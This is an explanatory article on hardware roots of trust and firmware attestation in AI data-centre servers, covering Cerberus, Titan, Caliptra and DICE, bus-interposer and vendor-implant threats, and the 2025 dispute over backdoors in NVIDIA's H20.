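Suppose someone intercepts a server during shipping, clips a flash programmer onto the BMC's flash chip and writes a modified firmware image that keeps the original version string. The board has a second BMC flash chip with a good copy of the firmware, and the operator has configured Cerberus to hold the BMC in reset during checks and to block firmware that fails them.

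1. Power comes on. Cerberus starts first and records its own firmware in register 0 of its five measurement registers, which work like those of a TPM. The BMC stays in reset.
2. Cerberus verifies the signature on the BMC's firmware manifest.
3. It reads the version string from the flash and finds that version in the manifest, because the attacker left the string alone.
4. It hashes the boot image. The hash differs from the one in the manifest.
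5. It records the failure in register 1 or 2 and keeps the BMC from booting the image. Under the milder "passive" policy, it would record the failure and let the BMC start anyway.
6. It turns to the second flash chip and applies the same manifest. This time the hashes match, so it connects the BMC to that chip and releases the reset.
7. The BMC starts from the good copy, and the operator can have that copy written back over the altered one.

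In Azure, Microsoft's central Host Attestation Service then checks the measurements and decides whether the host may join the fleet and run customers' work.

Cerberus would have missed the change if the attacker had altered only a later image that the manifest marks for checking after updates. Because the attacker used a hardware programmer, Cerberus would not have detected an update. It would have hashed the first image, found it intact and let the BMC start. The BMC's own secure boot would then have had to catch the change.

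A thorough attacker might also overwrite both flash chips. Edery (2020) anticipates a full overwrite in *Common Security Threats*, the Open Compute Project's list of threats, and calls for a recovery image that is not physically on the same flash. If every copy Cerberus can reach is bad, it can still keep the BMC from starting, but the operator has to supply a good image from elsewhere.

Another way to protect a server in transit is to prevent it from booting. *The PIT-Cerberus Framework* (Podder, Sovereign and colleagues, 2024) extends the Cerberus code so that the manufacturer locks the BIOS or the BMC before shipping and the chip unlocks it only for the authorised buyer. This prevents tampering that requires the machine to boot. It would not have stopped the attacker with the programmer, and the paper's threat model excludes physical tampering, including replacing the root-of-trust chip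 with another microcontroller.

### How the platform root judges the other parts

Cerberus can read the flash of the BMC and the main processor because it sits on their buses. For GPUs and network cards, it relies on each part's own root of trust, which may be a separate chip on the card or a block inside the card's main chip. Cerberus requests measurements from each of these component roots and compares them with its manifest, a role the Open Compute Project calls the platform root. The messages closely resemble those of SPDM, and both protocols have eight certificate slots.

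Cerberus first checks each part's certificate chain against the root certificates that the manifest allows. It then requests the firmware version, picks the matching manifest entry and compares the reported registers with it. Register 0 of a Cerberus device must cover at least all the updatable firmware the device loaded, its secure boot keys and the counters that prevent a return to old versions. The manifest can also set a rule for a single recorded value, for example that a counter be at least 7. Cerberus then hashes the raw value and compares the result with the device's log to confirm that it checked the same value the device measured.

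Timing matters a great deal here, since a card that has already started may have read the host's memory. Andersen and Edery (2021), in *Platform Security Overview*, a draft for the Open Compute Project, describe three arrangements:

- The platform root holds each card in reset, obtains its measurements and only then releases it. It repeats this whenever the card resets.
- The platform root collects measurements after the cards have started. This suits cards that can't report while in reset, but a hostile card has had time to act.
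- The BMC passes requests from an outside verifier to each card and returns the signed answers. Nobody has to trust the BMC to judge them.

The first is the strictest, and it depends on the board's hardware. Weimer and Hamdy allow the platform root to stop a failing component only if the server has a power controller that the root can command. Otherwise, the root can only record the failure.

Cerberus often reaches the cards through the BMC, which could block a signed report but not forge one. Cerberus has usually checked the BMC's firmware by then, which also helps.

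An operator can also use the registers to withhold a secret. The operator's server picks a random seed and derives two keys from it. With one it encrypts something the machine needs in order to work, and with the other it computes an authentication code:

code = HMAC(signing key, encrypted secret ‖ expected register values)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. The server sends the machine the package, with the seed in a form that only that machine's Cerberus chip can use. The chip recomputes both keys, checks the HMAC and releases the encryption key only if its registers hold exactly the expected values. The chip may send that key over the board in plain text and will release it again to anyone who submits the same package, so the specification requires that the key and the secret be used only once.

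### Titan, NVIDIA's external root and what Microsoft uses today

Google's Titan, which came before Cerberus, sits in the same place on the SPI bus. According to Frazelle, Titan holds the machine in reset until it has run code from its own ROM, tested its memory, and verified its own firmware and then the host's boot firmware. Titan also mixes a hash of its own firmware into its keys, so if Google fixes a bug in that firmware, it can issue new certificates that only patched chips can use. Sverdlik (2017), in *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip*, described Titan as proprietary, in contrast to Cerberus, but Google published an open version in October 2019.

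NVIDIA's external root of trust (ERoT), used in servers such as the DGX B300, is also a separate chip that protects another chip's firmware. But unlike Microsoft or Google, an operator who buys one of these servers gets the ERoT and the GPUs it protects from the same company. The ERoT may well catch firmware altered by an outsider, but it is not an independent check on NVIDIA.

Microsoft now spreads the functions of Cerberus over several chips. Newer Azure servers have a control module with Hydra, a BMC that Microsoft designed with security in mind. Hydra's built-in root of trust restricts access to the BMC's firmware, authenticates it and measures it. Kelly (2025), in slides for the Hot Chips conference, lists the module as the platform root of trust, alongside Caliptra. Microsoft also intends to put the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys, in every new server in its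 data centres. The chip's firmware is based on Project Cerberus, according to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*.

Microsoft still presents Cerberus as the anchor for Azure's firmware, but it is unclear how many servers have the original separate chip. With Hydra, the root of trust that guards the BMC has moved inside the BMC. It is still outside the main processor, the GPUs and the network cards, and still under the operator's control.

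### A device on the bus

The main objection, which the CHIPS Alliance raises in the Caliptra specification, is that a physical attacker can bypass a separate root of trust. One way is with an SPI interposer, a small device spliced into the bus wires that passes most traffic through and changes some of it.

An interposer between Cerberus and the BMC can defeat Cerberus's check even when the BMC's flash holds genuine firmware. Cerberus reads the flash, gets the right hash and releases the BMC. When the BMC requests its first block of code, the interposer substitutes its own code. The BMC then runs hostile firmware while the registers in Cerberus hold the expected values. Cerberus signs an accurate report of what is on the flash, and the verifier wrongly concludes that the BMC is running the genuine firmware.

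The interposer could also sit between the flash and Cerberus, delivering good bytes during the check and bad ones when the BMC loads its code. Cerberus might detect this by hashing everything again as it passes through. Microsoft did mention continuous measurement in its announcement, but Weimer and Hamdy's procedures hash the flash only at boot and after updates. Hashing in Cerberus doesn't help against an interposer between Cerberus and the BMC.

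A check inside the processor is better placed than one on a separate chip, because it applies to the bytes the processor receives. The guide to firmware security acknowledges in *Project Cerberus* that Boot Guard can mitigate attacks on the bus, although it verifies only the host's firmware, not the BMC's. Checks inside the processor can also fail. Frazelle recounts that in 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson found a flaw that let an attacker boot unsigned firmware despite Boot Guard.

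Supporters of the outside chip don't really dispute the objection. Edery's threat list covers rewriting the flash with a clip, which secure boot and attestation should detect at the next boot, but excludes changing traffic on the bus. It assumes physical security and "some level of trust in the supply chain". That assumption is fair for a server already locked in the operator's own building, but much weaker for the months before delivery. The Trusted Computing Group's draft on TPM interposers makes the opposite assumption.

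### Firmware the chip cannot read

Even if no one is tampering with the bus, Cerberus can hash only the flash it is wired to. If it can't read the firmware on a GPU or network card, the platform root must rely on the measurements that the card's own root reports. For the most valuable parts of an AI server, the operator's chip is therefore in much the same position as any other verifier. It can reject a card that reports the wrong hash, but it can't independently check whether the reported hash is true.

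A card maker can put a Cerberus-type chip on the card itself, between the card's processor and its flash. The chip then checks the firmware separately from the processor, but the card maker has chosen the chip and probably signs the chip's own firmware, so the operator loses the independence from the card maker that made an outside chip attractive.

The check also misses boot code in a chip's ROM and code that an attacker injects into a running BMC's memory without writing it to flash, because neither crosses the SPI bus. Edery therefore leaves such injection attacks to other security software.

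### What the outside chip still adds

The best answer to the threat of an interposer is that most attackers can't install one. An intruder who takes over a BMC through the network, or an administrator who misuses a password, can send commands to the flash but can't solder anything to the board. Cerberus can block those commands or reject the altered image at the next start. A remote attack can also hit thousands of servers in a night, while interposers have to be installed by hand, one server at a time.

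That argument is weaker at the factory, because an assembly plant would not have to open anything to fit the same extra component to every board. Physical access is also not always necessary, since a reprogrammed logic chip already on the bus could do what an interposer does.

The core of Caliptra can leave updates and recovery to a separate chip on the board. The CHIPS Alliance argues that moving recovery outside loses nothing, because a physical attacker can trivially defeat it wherever it is located. Cerberus was designed for that job, so Andersen and Edery treat an internal root for measurement and a separate chip for update and recovery as complements.

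The division of labour between the separate chip and the chips it guards is already changing. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, describes the new version as a complete root-of-trust subsystem, whereas version 1.0 offered identity and measurement. Chips that adopt the full subsystem will support update and recovery themselves and depend less on a separate chip.

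A whole server is still harder to repair than a single chip. Andersen and Edery arrange its parts in a hierarchy by which part can recover which. The top level is the smallest set that must work before anyone can recover the rest remotely, typically the BMC and, where the server has one, the separate root of trust. If the BMC's firmware fails, the separate chip may be the only part left on the board that can restore it without a visit from a technician.

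## The view that the root of trust belongs inside each chip

A separate chip can check a peripheral's firmware only as the peripheral loads it, and often cannot read that firmware at all. The alternative is to build the root of trust into the GPU, network chip or BMC that runs the firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began Caliptra, an open design for such a built-in root of trust, at the Open Compute Project in 2022. That December, CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, announced that Caliptra had joined the alliance.

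The block is a small computer with its own processor, ROM, cryptographic circuits and a locked store for keys. Caliptra was first meant for main processors, GPUs, network chips and solid-state drives. Version 2.0 extended it to BMCs, power supplies and programmable logic chips.

### The case for a root inside the chip

Caliptra copies its firmware image into memory inside the chip, checks that copy and runs it without rereading the flash. This prevents an interposer on the bus from swapping the image after the check, at least for Caliptra's own firmware. The CHIPS Alliance specification says an internal root has "a much higher detection bar" against physical attackers, so it claims only that the attack becomes harder.

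An internal root can also report settings that never appear on a bus outside the chip. Many chips have debug features that let an engineer read raw registers, including those that hold a tenant's unencrypted data. Another chip on the board cannot independently check whether such a feature is on. Caliptra receives the debug state over wires inside the chip and includes it in its keys and certificates.

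When the root of trust is inside each chip, the key that signs an attestation report is in the chip the report describes. A key in a separate chip identifies only that chip, so an attacker could leave that chip in place and replace the GPU beside it. If the key is inside the GPU, a replacement GPU has a different key.

The founders also wanted one design for every vendor. Data centre operators buy chips from many companies, and if each company uses its own root of trust, operators have to assess them all. The specification calls for chipmakers to adopt Caliptra's circuits and firmware without modification, so operators can learn one boot process and one certificate format. In Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip*, Partha Ranganathan of Google argued that an open design lets the whole community harden a block that everyone can trust. CHIPS Alliance (2025)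 also says Caliptra showed that shared development can bring products to market sooner.

Anyone can read the design. The Apache licence on the hardware code, ROM and firmware allows any company to use them. According to Bryankel, the project also publishes its test benches and results with each release. Fewer companies control the design, though. CHIPS Alliance gives the seats on the technical committee to the four founding companies, all of which design data-centre chips themselves. The committee settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

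Chips that share a design also share its flaws, so an error in Caliptra's ROM would stay in every chip made with that version. Ranganathan's argument about collective hardening is the best answer, because one public design gets more scrutiny than many private ones, but the argument holds only if people actually do the reviews.

The Caliptra block needs little silicon. Bryankel puts the complete version 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. According to the specification, Caliptra should take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip. The bigger drawback is time, because a company has to design a new chip to include it. An operator can't add Caliptra to a GPU it already owns, whereas a board designer can put a Cerberus-type chip next to an old processor.

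### How a chip starts in passive mode

Caliptra 1.x had a single way of working, which version 2.x keeps as "passive mode". In this mode, Caliptra checks and measures its own firmware. For everything else in the GPU or network chip, the chip's own startup code sends Caliptra the measurements. The order is as follows:

1. Power comes on, and the chip's own ROM and Caliptra's ROM both start.
2. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic circuits, recovers the chip's secret and derives the device's identity keys. It then signals that it is ready.
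3. The chip's ROM may already have loaded code or settings that affect security. It sends Caliptra a measurement of each, which Caliptra's ROM stores, or "stashes".
4. The chip's ROM passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM verifies the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
5. The chip's own firmware continues to start in stages. Each stage fetches the next one, verifies it, measures it and deposits the measurement in Caliptra before running it.
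6. Caliptra's firmware signs reports of the measurements it has collected.

Caliptra's ROM can stash at most eight measurements. A ninth causes a fatal error, according to the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance. The main specification requires a chip that exceeds the limit to disable attestation until its next cold reset, the kind that follows a loss of power. This rule is sensible because a report missing the ninth measurement would look complete. The limit applies only until Caliptra's firmware is running, so a designer whose chip loads many pieces of code early in boot can load that firmware sooner.

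Measuring each stage before it runs protects the record as it does in a TPM, but passive mode depends heavily on the chip's own ROM and early firmware. Caliptra receives only hashes, not the code they represent, so it will sign a false hash just as it would a true one. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table as "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra" (the SoC, or system on a chip, is the larger chip that contains the Caliptra block). The table gives a mitigation for most threats, but the field for this one is blank.

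### What subsystem mode adds

Caliptra 2.x offers a "subsystem mode" in which it also handles secure boot, updates and recovery for the rest of the chip. This mode adds a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit (MCU), and controllers for the chip's one-time fuses and its life-cycle state.

| | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1.x and 2.x | 2.x |
| What brings firmware into the chip | The chip's own ROM | The BMC at first, then the MCU |
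| What verifies the chip's other firmware | The chip's own startup code | Caliptra |
| Where the measurements come from | The chip's startup code sends them | Caliptra hashes most images itself |
| Update and recovery | Other circuits, or a separate chip on the board | The subsystem |

The BMC, or a similar part on the board, sends firmware to the chip over I3C, a two-wire bus that succeeds I2C. The first image is Caliptra's own firmware, which arrives in blocks of up to 256 bytes and goes through the same checks as in passive mode. A signed manifest follows, with the hashes of the chip's other images. Caliptra verifies the manifest with keys from its own firmware image.

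The third image is the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into a part of the MCU's memory that only Caliptra can reach at that point, hashes it there and checks the hash against the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" signal and the MCU starts running the image from that same memory. An attacker therefore cannot change the code between the check and its execution. The MCU then fetches the remaining firmware and requests authorisation from Caliptra for each image.

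Protection for that remaining firmware depends partly on the chipmaker. The specification forbids the chip to run an image before Caliptra authorises it, but the chipmaker has to design the circuits that enforce this outside the MCU's memory.

A chip that starts this way may not need its own flash for firmware. If an image fails its check, Caliptra reports the failure over the same interface, and the BMC can send a good copy. But the chip then depends on the BMC to deliver its firmware. A hostile BMC could keep a GPU from starting by sending nothing. It could also send an old signed image, which Caliptra would accept unless the image's security version was below the minimum recorded in the fuses.

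The MCU's firmware also limits how uniform the subsystem can be. To use the Caliptra name, a chipmaker must leave the core and the main subsystem circuits unchanged. But the MCU's firmware, which handles recovery and platform integration, comes as a development kit, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*. Each vendor adapts the kit to its chips' start-up sequences. Two chips with identical Caliptra circuits can therefore run different MCU firmware, which an operator has to assess separately.

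### The vendor's signature and the operator's

Both the vendor and the operator, whom the specification calls the owner, must sign Caliptra's firmware. Each signs twice, once with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, a common elliptic-curve method, and once with either ML-DSA-87 or LMS, both of which should withstand quantum computers.

At the factory, the vendor burns the hash of a list of its public keys into fuses. When an image arrives, Caliptra's ROM checks that list against the fused hash and confirms that the vendor has not revoked the keys in use. It also checks the operator's public keys if the chip holds a hash of them. It then verifies the four signatures on the image's header.

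The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hashes of the two parts of the firmware. The ROM checks these hashes, so the signatures cover every byte of the firmware and the two parts don't need their own signatures. Finally, the ROM rejects the image if its security version is below the minimum in the fuses. An operator who prefers to prevent rollback with a separate chip can use hardware with this check turned off.

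If the chip's fuses hold the hash of the operator's key, Caliptra rejects any firmware the operator has not signed, even if the vendor has signed it. If the fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whatever operator key comes with the image. Someone who obtained a vendor-signed image could then add an operator signature made with a new key, and the chip would still start. A verifier that expects a particular operator key can detect the change and reject the report, because Caliptra derives its own keys partly from the operator's key and lists the operator's key in a certificate.

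This gives operators some of the control that Microsoft sought with Cerberus. An operator with a fused key can hold back a release until its staff have examined it. In passive mode, though, the operator can hold back only Caliptra's own firmware. The much larger code that runs the GPU or network card goes through whatever secure boot the vendor has built.

### How DICE derives keys from code

Caliptra's keys depend on the firmware it starts. The method is DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. At each stage of startup, the running code computes a secret for the next stage:

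next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next code)

The running code passes the new secret, but not the old one, to the next stage. If any code in the sequence changes, every later secret changes too. Each stage turns its secret into a key pair, so changing the code also changes the public key.

Caliptra's firmware has two parts, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. "Mutable" means that an update can replace it. Caliptra derives four secrets in turn, starting from the chip's unique device secret (UDS):

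IDevID secret = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

LDevID secret = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID secret, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)

FMC secret = KDF(LDevID secret, "alias_fmc_cdi" ‖ register 0)

runtime secret = keyed hash(FMC secret, hash of the runtime firmware)

KDF stands for key derivation function, which here is built from HMAC. The quoted words are fixed labels that keep keys for different purposes separate. Field entropy is a random value that the operator can add when the chip arrives. The first two secrets depend only on the chip and this value, so they stay the same whatever firmware the chip runs.

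The ROM extends register 0 with nine settings, including the life-cycle state, whether debugging is on and the firmware's security version, then with the vendor's keys, the operator's keys and finally the FMC's hash. Turning on debugging therefore changes the keys Caliptra derives, even if the firmware stays the same. When someone unlocks debugging on a production chip, Caliptra also replaces the UDS with a publicly known value, so the chip can no longer authenticate as the original device.

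### A worked example with changed firmware

This example reuses the toy hash from the SPDM example, so the keyed hash is the last two digits of 7 × secret + measurement. To get a public key, the chip raises 2 to the power of the secret, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. For simplicity, register 0 holds just the hash of the FMC.

The LDevID secret is 58. The genuine FMC hashes to 15 and an altered one to 64. The altered FMC has passed the signature checks, perhaps because someone stole the signing keys.

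| Value | Genuine FMC | Altered FMC |
|---|---|---|
| LDevID secret | 58 | 58 |
| Hash of the FMC | 15 | 64 |
| FMC secret | 21 | 70 |
| FMC public key | 89 | 6 |
| Hash of the runtime firmware | 37 | 37 |
| Runtime secret | 84 | 27 |
| Runtime public key | 31 | 40 |

For the genuine code, 7 × 58 + 15 is 421, so the FMC secret is 21. The altered code gives 470, so its secret is 70. The runtime firmware is the same in both columns, but its keys differ because the code before it changed.

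Before the altered FMC runs, Caliptra's ROM issues a certificate that contains the hash 64 and the public key 6. The ROM signs the certificate with the LDevID private key and then erases the key. Certificates are public, so the altered FMC could send the verifier an old one with the values 15 and 89. But it needs the secret 21 to sign a new nonce with the key for 89, and it has only 70. Recovering 58 from 70 is easy with this toy function but infeasible with a real HMAC.

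DICE thus ties the hash in the certificate to the ability to sign, but it doesn't test whether the code is malicious. If the vendor itself released the altered FMC and published 64 as the reference value, the verifier would accept the certificate with 64 and 6.

### From the factory identity to a signed report

Each key in the sequence signs a certificate for the next, so a verifier can trace a report back to the vendor:

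| Key | What signs its certificate | What the certificate establishes |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The vendor's certificate authority | The vendor certified this chip at the factory |
| LDevID | The IDevID key | This chip holds the identity renewed by the operator |
| FMC alias | The LDevID key | The chip's security state, its signing keys and the hash of the FMC |
| Runtime alias | The FMC alias key | The hash and security version of the runtime firmware |
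| DPE key | The runtime alias key | Measurements of the chip's other firmware and settings |

An "alias" key identifies a device together with particular code. The DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service in Caliptra's runtime firmware, creates and uses keys for the rest of the chip. It lets a key sign only while the measurements in that key's certificate match the current state, so a valid DPE signature on a new nonce also shows that those measurements are current.

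A verifier works down the chain, first deciding whether to trust the LDevID, through either the vendor's certificate or one the operator issued. It then checks the FMC's measurements against its reference values, followed by the runtime firmware's. The order matters because the runtime firmware reports the measurements in the DPE certificate, and the verifier has no reason to believe them until it has approved that firmware.

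Firmware outside the Caliptra core usually answers SPDM requests and asks Caliptra for signatures. This firmware runs on one of the chip's own processors in passive mode and on the MCU in subsystem mode. A careful verifier can compare the measurements in the SPDM message with those in the DPE certificate, which come from Caliptra's own store.

In version 2.x, Caliptra derives identity and alias keys in pairs, using different labels to produce an ECDSA P-384 key and an ML-DSA-87 key from each secret. The ROM specification describes a parallel set of certificates for each algorithm. An attacker with a quantum computer might forge the ECDSA chain but should not be able to forge the ML-DSA chain, so the added protection depends on the verifier checking the ML-DSA chain.

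An ECDSA public key and signature take up 96 bytes each, compared with 2,592 and 4,627 bytes for the newer ML-DSA-87. The size difference adds up over a chain of five certificates, especially on the slow management buses that often carry SPDM.

### Updates while the chip is running

A TPM's registers can go out of date when a peripheral accepts new firmware without a restart. Caliptra handles this for its own runtime firmware by keeping two registers. One holds only the current measurement, and the other is cumulative, so each update extends it.

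Suppose that version B of the firmware has a serious hole, while A and C are sound. One GPU went from A straight to C, and another went from A through B to C. Both now run C, and their current registers match. Their cumulative registers differ:

A then C: hash(hash(0 ‖ A) ‖ C)

A, B, then C: hash(hash(hash(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C)

The device also supplies a log of its updates, and the verifier repeats the hashes to check that they produce the value in the register. If someone deletes B from the log, the result no longer matches the register. While B was running, an attacker could have altered other measurements in Caliptra's memory, but could not have erased the evidence that B ran. The operator can restart the GPU that ran B and leave the other alone.

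Caliptra keeps similar histories for other firmware in the chip, with a counter for each component. If the log shows firmware A at count 0 and firmware B at count 2, and the counter now stands at 4, the verifier can work out that the component started twice with A and then three times with B, even though the log does not list ordinary resets.

Keys that depend on this history can make stored secrets inaccessible after a restart. An operator may lock a secret so that a TPM releases it only to a chip that can use a particular DPE key. After updates from A to B to C, the key reflects all three versions. At the next restart, the chip loads C directly and derives a different key, so it can no longer obtain the secret. To avoid this, DPE can compute the public key that the chip will have after the restart, and the operator can lock the secret to that key instead. This works only if Caliptra's own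 firmware will be the same after the restart.

For secrets that should survive ordinary updates, the ROM provides a "key ladder" tied to the security version. The ROM starts from the LDevID secret and applies a one-way function once for each step from the highest possible version down to the current one. If the highest version were 10, firmware at version 7 would receive a key after three steps, and firmware at version 6 after four. Version 7 can apply the function once more to compute version 6's key, so it can read older secrets. The function can't be reversed, so firmware with a known vulnerability cannot read secrets stored under the version that fixed it.

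### What the specification covers in the supply chain

The specification's central supply-chain aim is to prove that a device runs genuine firmware, so that "the device manufacturer can vouch for its authenticity and integrity". A second aim is that the owner should be able to ensure that the device accepts only authorised updates. Caliptra's design supports both aims when the attacker is an outsider. If someone rewrote a GPU's flash in a warehouse, the altered firmware would fail the signature checks. An old release would show up in the measurements even if the chip still accepted it.

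"Genuine" in this aim means approved by the manufacturer, so it includes a vendor-signed implant.

CHIPS Alliance also lists what the specification does not cover:

- how a foundry integrates the design;
- physical countermeasures in the chip's layout;
- analogue circuits;
- testing and initialisation after manufacture, which outside companies often do;
- certification.

The specification also doesn't cover the security of the manufacturing process that creates and registers the chip's secrets, or attacks that open the chip's package. Caliptra's threat model does, however, include attacks from outside the package, such as disturbing the power supply to make the processor skip a check, or measuring its power use to infer a key. According to the specification, an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time" for such work. The countermeasures are strongly recommended, and their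 effectiveness depends on how each chipmaker implements them.

These exclusions weaken the argument from openness. Publishing Caliptra's code helps reviewers find mistakes in the shared design and makes it harder to hide a backdoor in that code. But the code covers less than two million gates, while most of a large GPU is the chipmaker's own design, and an implant in the rest of the GPU would not appear in the published code. An implant added during fabrication would not appear in it either, and nothing in Caliptra proves that the foundry fabricated the published circuits and added nothing else.

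### Which products contain Caliptra

After talking to engineers at the 2022 Open Compute Project summit, the newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought for their data centres. In October 2025, Bryankel reported "broad adoption" but named no products. Evidence that individual products use Caliptra is more limited.

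The clearest case is Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a family of control chips that provide root-of-trust functions for a whole server. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in this family. According to Axiado, Caliptra measures the firmware of the chip's Secure Vault, while the vault handles update and recovery. The company has demonstrated the combination on platforms with AMD's EPYC Genoa and Turin processors, but Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration is not evidence that the AMD processors contain it. Neither the demonstration nor the availability of the option shows how many servers use Caliptra.

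ASPEED's AST2700, a BMC chip, probably has a built-in root of trust. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a third-party tutorial on adapting OpenBMC to the chip, describes it as the first 64-bit Arm BMC chip with a Caliptra root of trust. ASPEED's own documentation would be stronger evidence.

It is unclear whether AMD's newest GPUs, the Instinct MI400 series, contain Caliptra. The launch announcement (AMD, 2026) lists security features including secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but does not mention Caliptra. It also gives no shipping date, so it does not show that customers have the GPUs.

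Membership in the Caliptra project is a poor guide to which chips contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance counts Marvell, Nuvoton, ScaleFlux and ASPEED in the Caliptra community, but a company can contribute code or attend meetings without putting the block in a chip. NVIDIA is a founder of the project and helped design Caliptra, but that does not establish that a given NVIDIA GPU contains it.

New versions of the design also come out before the chips that use them. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware code for version 2.1 in October 2025, but a chipmaker still had to integrate, test and fabricate it. Axiado's option is based on version 1.0, which has only the passive mode. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit on version 2.2, which lets a chip receive its firmware over USB as well as I3C.

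An operator who has a device can use an SPDM requester to download its certificate chain and read the names in it. Caliptra's ROM issues the LDevID certificate from a fixed template, which in the specification includes the name "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID". Another design could use the same name, so the operator still relies on the vendor's certificate for the IDevID key to establish that a real Caliptra block issued the LDevID certificate.

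## The view that a device cannot clear its own vendor

Microsoft's Cerberus and the CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra put the root of trust in different places, but in both designs the verifier usually learns from a device's vendor which firmware is good. Sceptics conclude that attestation cannot clear the vendor. A GPU's attestation report can show that the GPU runs the firmware its vendor released, but not that the firmware is harmless.

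### The argument in steps

Suppose that a GPU's vendor has hidden an implant in the firmware. The operator requests a signed report and checks it in the usual way, but everything the operator relies on comes from the vendor:

1. The vendor designed the chip, including the circuits that take the measurements and hold the signing key.
2. The vendor certified that key at the factory, so the verifier accepts the signature on the vendor's word.
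3. The vendor signed the firmware, so secure boot lets it run.
4. The vendor published the hash of that same firmware as the reference value.

The verifier therefore finds a match, even though the GPU has measured its firmware correctly and nobody has forged anything.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its network cards and switches, names NVIDIA as both the endorser and the reference value provider. For GPUs, NVIDIA generates the reference values as part of the driver and firmware builds, then signs and hosts the files. If someone slipped an implant into the source code before such a build, the build would also produce a matching reference value, even if nobody else at the company knew about the implant.

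The argument is weaker when the attacker has stolen only the firmware signing key. Secure boot would accept the attacker's firmware, but its hash would not be in any reference manifest, so a verifier that requires a match would reject it. To pass that check, the attacker would also need the key that signs the manifests or access to the build system.

An operator with Cerberus can delay or refuse a release, but needs information other than the vendor's hash to judge whether the release is safe.

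A silicon implant is even harder to detect, because measurement begins with code in ROM and circuits that compute hashes, and nothing measures these beforehand. An implant in the circuits can also leave the firmware unchanged. It might copy part of the memory whenever a certain value arrives, while every hash in the report stays correct.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the general argument in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source code, it builds both of these behaviours, the backdoor and the self-copying, into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the tampered source, and the backdoor would remain in the compiled programs with no trace in any source code. He warned that such tampering gets harder to detect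 at lower levels of a machine.

None of this means that vendors plant implants, and signed reports would still have some value if one did. If researchers later discovered the implant, an operator who had stored the reports could tell which machines ran that firmware. The vendor's signature on the image would also make its origin hard to deny.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA and required it to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, and to submit supporting materials. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited claims attributed to unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies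 were mature. The regulator described no specific flaw in the chip.

NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

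NVIDIA expanded on its denial that August in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that any secret control would be a gift to hackers, citing the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The post recommends independent validation as a general principle but offers no test a buyer could run on an H20 and doesn't mention attestation.

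Attestation could have given buyers good evidence that no outsider had rewritten the measured firmware during shipping, provided their H20s reported the measurements NVIDIA had published. Buyers could also have compared reports to see whether one of them had received different firmware from the rest. But NVIDIA made the H20 for one market, so identical firmware on every H20 would not rule out a feature aimed at that market.

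Attestation couldn't have settled the regulator's question. A shutdown function in NVIDIA's own firmware would be part of the reference value, and one in the circuits would not affect the measurements. NVIDIA could also add such a function later in a signed update, although a buyer can decline updates.

A buyer can look for some evidence without the vendor's help. Remote shutdown needs a signal, and tracking has to send something out, so both may show up in network traffic. According to Geopolitechs, China's Ministry of State Security advised users ten days before the summons to check device logs and watch for abnormal traffic because of possible backdoors in foreign products. Monitoring traffic would miss an implant that is waiting for a date or a trigger hidden in ordinary data, because it produces no unusual traffic.

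The US proposals that alarmed the regulator concerned location more than shutdown. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require companies to verify that exported chips stay in authorised places. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require mechanisms such as a kill switch. That clause limits what the law would require of NVIDIA, but it doesn't help a buyer check what is in a chip.

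The dispute ended commercially, without a technical finding. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged firms from using the H20, especially for government work. According to Brookings, the authorities cited security concerns in telling AI companies not to buy it, and NVIDIA stopped making it.

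### Reviewers from outside the vendor

An operator who can't read a vendor's firmware can rely on an outside reviewer who has read it. Large data-centre companies already hired such reviewers, but the assurances usually went only to the company that hired them. Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 to make the results available to everyone (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*).

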